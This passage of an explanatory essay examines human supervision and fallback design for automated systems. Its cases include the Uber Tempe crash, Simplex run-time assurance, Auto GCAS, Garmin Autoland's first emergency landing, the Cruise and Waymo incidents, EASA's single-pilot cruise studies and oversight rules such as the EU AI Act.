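NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. When investigators returned at the same time of night, a police officer driving towards the site could see a colleague dressed like the woman from about 194 metres, but the officer was driving at only 8 kilometres per hour and knew that someone would be there. Drivers in takeover experiments needed nearly three seconds on average, so an attentive operator might not have avoided the collision. NTSB concludes that such an operator would probably have had time either to avoid it or to reduce its force.

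The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency and listed Uber's weak safeguards against it among the contributing factors. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed each operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Its occasional checks had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

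Uber also knew that people might cross in unexpected places. It used motorised dummies to train operators for this, and operators said they met such people routinely. In effect, the company relied on its operators to handle a risk that the system did not model, without making sure that they were watching.

### What supervisors do catch

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators probably dealt with some of the people whom the software did not account for, but the record doesn't separate what the operators caught from what the software handled itself. In one earlier incident, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and steered into a parked car. That may well have prevented a worse crash, but it also shows that interventions can do damage.

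The best experimental evidence in favour of supervisors comes from Casner's pilots, who remarked on 47 of the 48 hidden faults. Bainbridge offers a reason. She observed that people who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for the task, but may be poor at noticing changes in others. A pilot holding an altitude has to look at the altimeter, whereas the operator in Tempe could look away for 26.5 seconds, as she had on an earlier lap, without affecting the car's steering.

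Even an attentive supervisor cannot detect some failures by looking at single cases. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a paper based on three case studies, cites an Amazon recruiting tool that scored job applicants from 1 to 5 and was biased against women. Recruiters had too many applicants and too little time to question the scores. Even with more time, a recruiter who saw one plausible score after another might have missed the bias, because finding it requires comparing the scores of men and women as groups. The paper also warns that people without enough time or training may approve the machine's decisions without questioning them.

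### Keeping supervisors able to help

Practice helps most when it covers the skills that fade. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and recognise abnormal situations. This suggests airlines should not spend all their practice time on hand-flying.

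The kind of practice matters too. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better on the hidden faults than those who didn't, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly during each shift.

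People's minds wander less during manual flight, which suggests that active tasks keep their attention on the job, but the task has to be related to what they are supervising. In the 1993 experiment, steering and managing fuel drew attention away from the monitoring. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, a proposal to change the division of work between person and machine over time. It is meant to keep most of the benefits of automation while preserving people's awareness and ability to take over.

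In the 1993 results, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, which might also suggest making automation less consistent. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

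Companies can also supervise the supervisors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, and programmed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. Bainbridge would probably have trusted the technical changes more, because she held that automatic alarms have to do the basic monitoring for rare events and that automatic systems should fail obviously. A better detector reports some failures that would otherwise go unreported, and people handle reported failures much better.

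### How much to count on a supervisor

In the earlier example, situations outside the model caused disasters at a rate of 10^-6 per hour. To bring this down to 10^-9, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, a supervisor would have to prevent 99.9% of these disasters and cause no new ones. The experiments fall far short of showing that. Even when all 16 of Casner's pilots noticed a fault, the result only rules out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 17%. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 silent failures without a miss.

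A safety analysis therefore needs unusually strong evidence to assume that the human will always respond correctly to a failure the system does not report. The assumption is most reasonable when the problem affects something the person is already using, develops over minutes, and calls for a response the person has practised in unannounced drills. It is least reasonable when a hazard appears suddenly after hundreds of uneventful hours, as in Tempe. In that situation, a supervisor can add to the protection an automatic brake provides but is a poor replacement for the brake.

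## What a system can do when no human can take over

When a car's driver's seat is empty or an aircraft's only pilot has passed out, the system has to reach safety by itself, possibly just after its main software has gone wrong. Engineers can prepare for this by adding a second controller simple enough that they can prove it works.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

In a design called Simplex, a main controller, such as a neural network, does the everyday work, although nobody has proved that it is safe. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A monitor decides which of the two controls the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the design in a tutorial on software that checks another controller's actions as it runs.

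The monitor repeats one check many times a second. It takes the action that the main controller proposes, predicts the situation just afterwards, and works out whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still succeed. The switching condition is

if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u; otherwise, carry out the backup's action

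Here x is the current state, u is the proposed action, and F is the model that predicts the next state. S is the safe region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. S excludes many states in which nothing bad has happened yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but it cannot brake in time to avoid the wall.

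Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a wall. The backup slows the car at 6 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. At speed v, the car needs v² ÷ 12 metres to stop, which is 33.3 metres at its current speed.

| Distance to wall | Proposed action | Distance 0.1 s later | Stopping distance by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
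| 40 m | Speed up at 3 m/s² | 38.0 m | 34.3 m | Action allowed |
| 36 m | Speed up at 3 m/s² | 34.0 m | 34.3 m | Backup brakes |
| 36 m | Keep the same speed | 34.0 m | 33.3 m | Action allowed |
| 34 m | Keep the same speed | 32.0 m | 33.3 m | Backup brakes |

In the last row, the backup starts braking 34 metres from the wall and stops the car about 70 centimetres short of it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common alternative, which shrinks the safe region by the most that the state could change in one time step, about 2 metres here. The backup takes over as soon as the car leaves the smaller region.

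The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returns control to the main controller too early, the two controllers may keep alternating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore delays the switch until the backup controller has stabilised the system.

The main advantage is that the proof covers the monitor and the backup and does not depend on how the main controller works, so a company can retrain the controller's neural network without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, even with the monitor in place.

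### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if F and S describe the real machine. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 50 metres to stop. The monitor would still start braking only 34 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 41 kilometres per hour.

Engineers could always assume the weaker braking. The car would be safe on both surfaces, but on a dry road the backup would take over about 17 metres earlier than necessary. Some monitors instead predict a range of possible outcomes and switch to the backup if any of them is unsafe. As with robust optimisation, someone has to choose that range in advance.

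Working out S, the set of states from which the backup can recover, is easy for a car and a wall but can be impractical for a machine with many moving parts. Engineers may then have to use a smaller region that they can prove is safe, so the backup interrupts more often. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the switching rule can be only as good as the description of S.

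A monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from each predicted state instead of calculating the whole region. The further ahead it simulates, the less accurate the result may be. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks of this kind so that the backup does not have to be proved safe in advance. In such designs, a machine that cannot find a new safe plan follows the last one that passed the check. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled simulated groups of F-16 fighters without collisions, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

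*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee requires both the monitor and the backup to work in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. If all three programs run on one computer, a single fault can therefore stop them all.

Finally, the monitor protects only against the dangers engineers included when they defined safety. A monitor that checks the distance to walls won't protect a cyclist the sensors miss. Simplex protects well against bad decisions by the main controller, but much less when both controllers rely on the same wrong information about their surroundings.

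### A machine that rescues its pilot

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, a system called Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

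Auto GCAS predicts the path of that one manoeuvre and starts it if the path comes too close to the terrain. Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single needless rescue would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late Auto GCAS should act. The designers concluded that a rescue would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system also stays inactive if a part it relies on has failed, because a wrong reading of which way is up could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

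### The first emergency use of Autoland

Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain, so it saves an unconscious pilot only if he wakes up in time to fly home. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which US regulators first certified in May 2020 for small aircraft, is designed to finish the flight. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically, for example after a loss of cabin pressure.

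According to The Air Current, Autoland first keeps the wings level, or climbs if high ground is nearby, while it chooses an airport by comparing factors such as runway size, wind and rain. It then flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines, announcing its plans by radio along the way.

Autoland completed its first real emergency landing on 20 December 2025. Daleo reports in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* that a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. A linked system that automatically descends to thicker air engaged first, and then Autoland engaged. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there at about 2:20 p.m., according to an FAA statement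 quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

On the way, a synthetic voice repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious and watching. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the operator's explanation of why the pilots left the system on. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming, and did not know why the pressure had dropped. The operator also said the emergency systems were all-or-nothing, and that the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

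Low cabin pressure can make pilots pass out, but it does not prove that they have. Autoland wrongly treated the crew as incapacitated. It still landed the plane safely because Garmin had designed it to land without the crew's help.

The error affected communication. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The tower controller, who could not reach them, treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio and held other traffic. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) initially reported that the pilot was incapacitated and was later corrected.

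The assumption that the crew is incapacitated also affects how reliable Autoland has to be. Airliners that land automatically in thick fog need two or three copies of key equipment. Garmin persuaded regulators to relax some of these standards because an aircraft with no working pilot is likely to crash anyway. In an invented example, Autoland fails in one emergency in 100. It removes about 99% of the risk for unconscious pilots, who would almost certainly crash without it. Able pilots who would crash in only one such emergency in 1,000 face ten times the risk if they use Autoland, unless they notice its failures and take over in time.

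Pilots who want to monitor Autoland have little guidance. The Air Current found that the King Air's manual supplement does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again. The FAA-approved supplement also limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator defended the crew by citing the captain's authority to depart from any rule in an emergency.

The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB began gathering information to decide whether to open its own. The FAA said its findings might lead to changes in training and procedures. Garmin began to reconsider its assumption that nobody in the cockpit would be able to fly.

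In October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and this was still its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is only enough to rule out a success rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. The evidence for Autoland therefore comes mainly from Garmin's analysis and from flight tests that began in 2014. Garmin says Autoland does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, jammed controls or no fuel.

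### Stopping is also a decision

A driverless car has an easier option when no human can take over, because it can stop. Once it reaches a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the kerb, it may need no further control for hours. But choosing where and when to stop requires a model of what is around the car, including behind and underneath it.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. The taxi dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour, and she was seriously injured. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise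 recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, since a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another one. Suppose that staying put does 1 unit of harm on average and pulling over does 0.1, but that pulling over does 1,000 units if somebody is under the car. If p is the probability of that, the car should stay put when

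0.1 + 1,000 × p > 1

which means when p is above about one in 1,100. After hitting a pedestrian, a car that cannot tell where she is should not move. The Cruise car's software had the wrong account of the crash, so the manoeuvre that was meant to reduce the risk added to the injuries.

Stopping in the wrong place can also be dangerous. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants the SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably failed to reach a minimal risk condition. Such a car might count as level 3 instead of level 4, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

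### Help from a distance

For most driverless taxis, the person who can help is in an office. Waymo, the American company that runs the largest such service, has remote assistance staff in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They can respond to a car's requests for information and suggest what to do, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they do not drive it. Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car.

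Delay is one reason remote staff have this limited role. Waymo (2026) gives the typical one-way delay between car and office as 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 milliseconds from abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres between sending an image and receiving a reply, even if the person responds instantly. With normal reaction time added, remote staff would respond too late for emergency braking, but they can help a car that has already stopped or can wait safely for an answer.

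Advice from remote staff can also be wrong, so the car has to check it. In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. A car that checks advice strictly may also reject advice that would have got it moving.

### The San Francisco power cut

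On the day of the Autoland landing, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes also send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests that a backlog formed and cars waited in the road for answers.

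*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes the effects. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. But one stopped car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

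According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo counted 62 cars that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that emergency workers moved. The city recorded at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars, and thinks many more went unrecorded.

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars across the country. That can be enough when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need it at once. An invented example shows how quickly a queue forms. Suppose that 30 staff serve 800 cars and each request takes a minute. If every car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and the staff can handle 30. If every car instead needs help after five minutes of driving, the staff are always busy, and

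average time between answers for each car = 800 cars ÷ 30 answers per minute ≈ 27 minutes

The car drives for five minutes out of 27, gets help for one and waits in the road for the other 21. Doubling the staff or halving the number of cars on the road shortens the wait to about seven minutes. If each car needed help only after 30 minutes of driving, the original staff could keep up.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests for confirmation. It had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the December failure, it began sending cars information about regional outages so they could cross junctions without working traffic lights with less hesitation. This moves a decision from people back to the software, which is reasonable if the software was usually right. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it was, though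 Waymo has not said how many involved a human check.

The company could also have taken cars off the road sooner. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The suspension came at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters first found a Waymo car blocking the way to the burning substation. The city received most of its reports of stalled cars after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m.

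Waymo had some warning that its hotline could fail. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. A California law required companies to have, by July 2026, a phone line that lets emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

More staff would not help if the power cut also disabled the mobile network. Smith notes that cars which need remote advice in unusual conditions could then get none, and that the same event often causes both the unusual conditions and the network failure. He also saw robotaxis blocking one another, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. Designers who treat each car separately can miss this problem, because every car may have a good reason to stop even when together they block a street.

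### Tasks that can stop and tasks that cannot

What a backup must do depends on whether the task has a safe place to stop and how long the machine can stay there.

| Task | Possible fallback | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Software agent editing files | Pause before the next action | Other work may depend on the result |
| Driverless taxi on a quiet street | Park at the kerb | Someone may be under the car or need to get past |
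| Car on a motorway | Stop on the shoulder or in the lane | Other drivers must avoid it until someone moves it |
| Drone that can hover | Land where it is | The ground below must be clear |
| Trading program | Stop trading | It can still lose money on what it already owns |
| Spacecraft near another | Enter an orbit that keeps them apart | Later disturbances may require fuel |
| Aeroplane | Circle at a safe height | It must land before its fuel runs out |

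When stopping is safe, the backup can be much simpler than the main system, and engineers have a realistic chance of proving that it works. They still have to check that the backup stays safe when many machines use it at once.

An aeroplane can circle to gain time, but it must eventually land. A backup system therefore needs much of what the main system needs, including navigation, weather reports and a model of how the aircraft handles near the ground. This makes the backup harder to prove safe and gives it more ways to fail along with the main system. An airliner avoids much of this problem by carrying two pilots, either of whom can land if the other cannot.

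## When a human must remain

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one of an airliner's two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. To judge such a proposal, regulators can demand proof that it is as safe as current practice, compare accident records, or write rules about who must watch and who must respond.

### Sleeping on the job

*Travel Tomorrow* reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, for approval of the idea between 2019 and 2022. EASA calls the arrangement "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing. One aim is to use fewer pilots on long flights, where airlines now carry extra crew so that everyone can rest.

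European rules already allow a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new plan would extend the time one pilot flies alone to about two and a half hours. The pilot flying would be the only supervisor, and the sleeping pilot would become a fallback user.

EASA required the arrangement to be at least as safe as having two pilots on duty, and it commissioned a study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre. The researchers listed the events a crew might face in cruise, from a radio call to a fire, and compared how one pilot and two pilots would handle each (Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

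### An engine fire after a nap

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes an experiment on sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. Five crews were put in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning, after about three and a half hours of sleep. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat.

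For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews finished the full rest period and had the same fire 40 minutes afterwards, when any grogginess should have worn off.

| Average time from the fire warning | First officer just woken | First officer awake for longer |
|---|---|---|
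| Crew presses the fire button | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| Crew releases the first extinguisher | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Crew releases the second extinguisher | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Warning clears | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

Both groups took about the same time on the urgent steps. The step in the last row is not urgent, and the gap there comes largely from one crew that took 11 minutes. But one of the three newly woken first officers did not think he was fit to act, so his captain did both jobs.

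The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions but struggled to recruit pilots. With only five crews, they could not test whether the differences were due to chance. The airport closure also gave the sleepers about four minutes to wake up before the fire, and a sudden failure might not allow that much time.

Staying awake alone was hard too. Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They could not have coffee or food during the test, which probably made the fatigue worse. Some avoided moving or calling the cabin for fear of waking their colleague. Crews whose rest period ended early said it was hard to start working as a team again.

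### Diversions chosen alone

In the second experiment, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) studied the decisions of nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). Each crew flew twice. On one flight, a passenger became increasingly ill, and on the other, two hydraulic systems failed. This time the captain was the one resting, but stayed awake outside the simulator and returned about two minutes after the copilot called.

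In eight of the 18 runs, the copilot chose a new airport and diverted without waiting for the captain to return to duty. Four of those eight crews changed the choice once the captain was involved. One copilot had picked Lisbon, where the only available runway direction meant landing with a strong tailwind. He spotted the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain.

Waiting also had risks. After the hydraulic failure, one copilot kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could join the decision, although the aircraft's instructions were to land as soon as possible and the closest airports were in Britain and Ireland. Another copilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because a second alarm sounded.

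The experiment barred the returning captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. Captains broke this rule on five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones. Many pilots thought a fixed wait was unrealistic in an emergency. People also judge their own grogginess badly, so a captain may feel ready too early.

All the copilots carried out the hydraulic checklist correctly, and several said the A350's automation made it manageable. The experiment shows a second pilot catching mistakes that the first had already acted on. Because every run included a solo period, it does not show how often two pilots working together from the start would have picked the wrong airport.

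### Incapacitated pilots

A pilot flying alone may also fall ill. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flights with only one pilot aboard, cites US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Incapacitations on charter and other on-demand flights led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot.

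A pilot is completely incapacitated for medical reasons less than once per million flight hours. If the aircraft's systems failed to hold it steady and wake the other pilot in one such case out of 1,000, the risk of disaster would be below 10^-9 per flight hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system.

Partial impairment is a much harder problem. Pilots in the study's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The figure is rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include tiredness. But if it is right, no more than one case in two million could end in disaster if the risk is to stay within the same limit. A monitor would have to recognise confusion and poor judgment, in addition to a pilot slumped in the seat.

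In a 1971 simulator study, human colleagues took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to notice a pilot's subtle incapacitation. Even so, Zon and Roelen found no single device that could match them. A colleague can notice sweating or an odd remark and then ask a question. Eye-tracking cameras may have trouble with sunglasses, and software that checks for strange control inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods. Simons and Maher (2025) also conclude that suitable sensors are either unavailable or not reliable enough.

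A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can function for about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

Healthy pilots also need the toilet a little over every two hours on average, which is shorter than the planned solo period. A pilot who cannot wait would have to leave the controls to someone who has just woken up.

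### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

The manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot, but did not describe the equipment, what it could detect, or the systems that would help a returning pilot catch up. Zon and Roelen could not estimate how well any of this would work. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", mainly because of incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking.

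The study did not find that solo cruise is more dangerous. Its experiments were far too small to show that, and the researchers never tested the manufacturers' planned systems. The result still matters because whoever wants to remove the pilot must prove that it is safe. If opponents had to prove harm instead, the same evidence would not have stopped the plan.

EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to prove its benefits on flights with two working pilots. This order is sensible because the second pilot is there to catch what the new equipment misses while engineers collect data on it. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 even before the study ended.

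Airbus has said it is studying the use of one pilot during cruise, not for whole flights. Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) quotes an industry source who said that an A350 adapted for this would have more automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that keeps working in more situations. AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* reports that the Airbus executive Christian Scherer considers single-pilot flight "technologically feasible". He also sees little difference between one pilot and none, because an aircraft with one pilot must be able to cope if that pilot collapses.

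Scherer's point implies a high standard for automation on flights with one pilot aboard. The standard is lower for solo cruise, because the automation only has to keep the aircraft safe until the sleeping pilot is ready. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes.

Pilots' unions oppose both ideas. In AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished* (2025), Wendy Morse of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American union, says the motive is cost and the plans are only on hold. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA president Jason Ambrosi says two pilots check each other's work, share the load in a crisis and can replace each other.

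The unions have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the simulator results support Ambrosi's point about checking. The savings are less certain, as Zon and Roelen expect none unless regulators also let crews work longer hours. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried about that change because waking a colleague early might then leave the crew unable to complete the flight legally, giving a tired pilot another reason not to ask for help.

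### Judging by results

Unlike airliners, some taxis already operate without a human at the controls, and regulators can look at their crash records. In a 2025 paper, the Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used police crash reports to compare 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January of that year, with human driving in the same cities. They left out motorways, corrected for injuries not reported to the police, and adjusted for the parts of each city where the cars drove most.

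| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Crashes between vehicles at junctions, with an injury | 96% lower |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re looked at insurance claims, which depend more on fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers.

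Waymo took part in both studies, and it decides where and when its cars drive. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. Swiss Re partly accounted for this by also comparing Waymo with recent car models, and Waymo still had far fewer claims. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat, but not all drivers are attentive and sober.

These results are strong evidence that a system with an incomplete model can be safer than people on average. Waymo's software surely leaves out many things a driver would understand, but it rules out drunk driving and phone use at the wheel, which cause many ordinary crashes.

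The record is much weaker evidence about rare events. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. After 56.7 million miles without a death, its rate could still be more than four times the human rate. Injury crashes are common enough to compare much sooner, but a car that avoids minor crashes may not avoid deadly ones equally well.

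A driverless fleet can also fail all at once because thousands of cars run the same software, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. In an invented example, a fleet of 10,000 cars has 50 crashes in a normal year, compared with the 200 that human drivers would have had. But on one day in ten years, unusual conditions trigger a software flaw that makes a fifth of the cars crash.

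average crashes per year = 50 + (2,000 ÷ 10) = 250

The fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, but in about nine years out of ten it looks four times safer on its record. More mileage in normal conditions would not reveal the flaw. During San Francisco's power cut, hundreds of cars stopped for the same reason on the same day, which was a mild case of this kind of failure.

Good results can therefore justify taking the driver out of the car, but the company still needs people in its control room to notice a failure shared across the fleet and stop the cars.

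### Who the law tells to watch

Rules often assign jobs to people whose ability to do them has not been measured. The UN's draft Regulation 185 would cover automated driving systems in general, whereas Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. Countries can still block the draft until the end of January 2027. If it is adopted, according to the United Nations, it takes effect immediately, except in countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet. China is outside this treaty system and has its own standard, GB 44721:2026.

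The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI, which includes most credit scoring, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act set August 2026 as the date this requirement would take effect for such uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest.

In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank regulators asked banks to have each model challenged by qualified people who had not built it and had enough authority to get it changed. The guidance focused on checking the model rather than each decision.

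| Rules | Who must watch | Who must respond | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Nobody in the car while the system is driving | A fallback user, if the design includes one | The car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained people chosen by the organisation using the system | The same people, who must be able to override or stop it | The article requires no automatic fallback |
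| US bank guidance, 2011 version | Independent reviewers, who test the model and track its results | Managers, who can restrict or replace the model | The guidance required no automatic fallback |

The rules differ most in the last column. The driving rules require the machine to have a plan in case the human fails to respond, while Article 14 relies more on the human. It requires makers to ensure that overseers are aware of automation bias, but the experiments on supervision suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match, but they may well make the same mistake if both see the same computer-generated match first.

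### Does a human still help when the machine is better?

Some people want a human involved in every critical decision, however well the machine has performed. They argue that a person can recognise a situation nobody planned for, and that someone should be answerable when lives are at stake. Pilots' unions take this position on airliners.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people become complacent when they oversee a reliable system, so a human check may add little once the machine is far better than people. They still think high-stakes decisions should generally not depend on an automated tool unless it is significantly better than people at that particular task. They prefer to divide the work so that people and machines each do the parts they are good at.

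A simple calculation shows why the machine's error rate matters. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's mistakes but also wrongly changes one in 200 of its correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate with the reviewer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | The reviewer helps |
| 1% | 1.0% | Almost no difference |
| 0.1% | 0.55% | The reviewer makes things worse |

A real reviewer's behavior would probably change as the machine improved. After seeing 1,000 correct decisions in a row, a reviewer may stop objecting at all, and would then do neither harm nor good.

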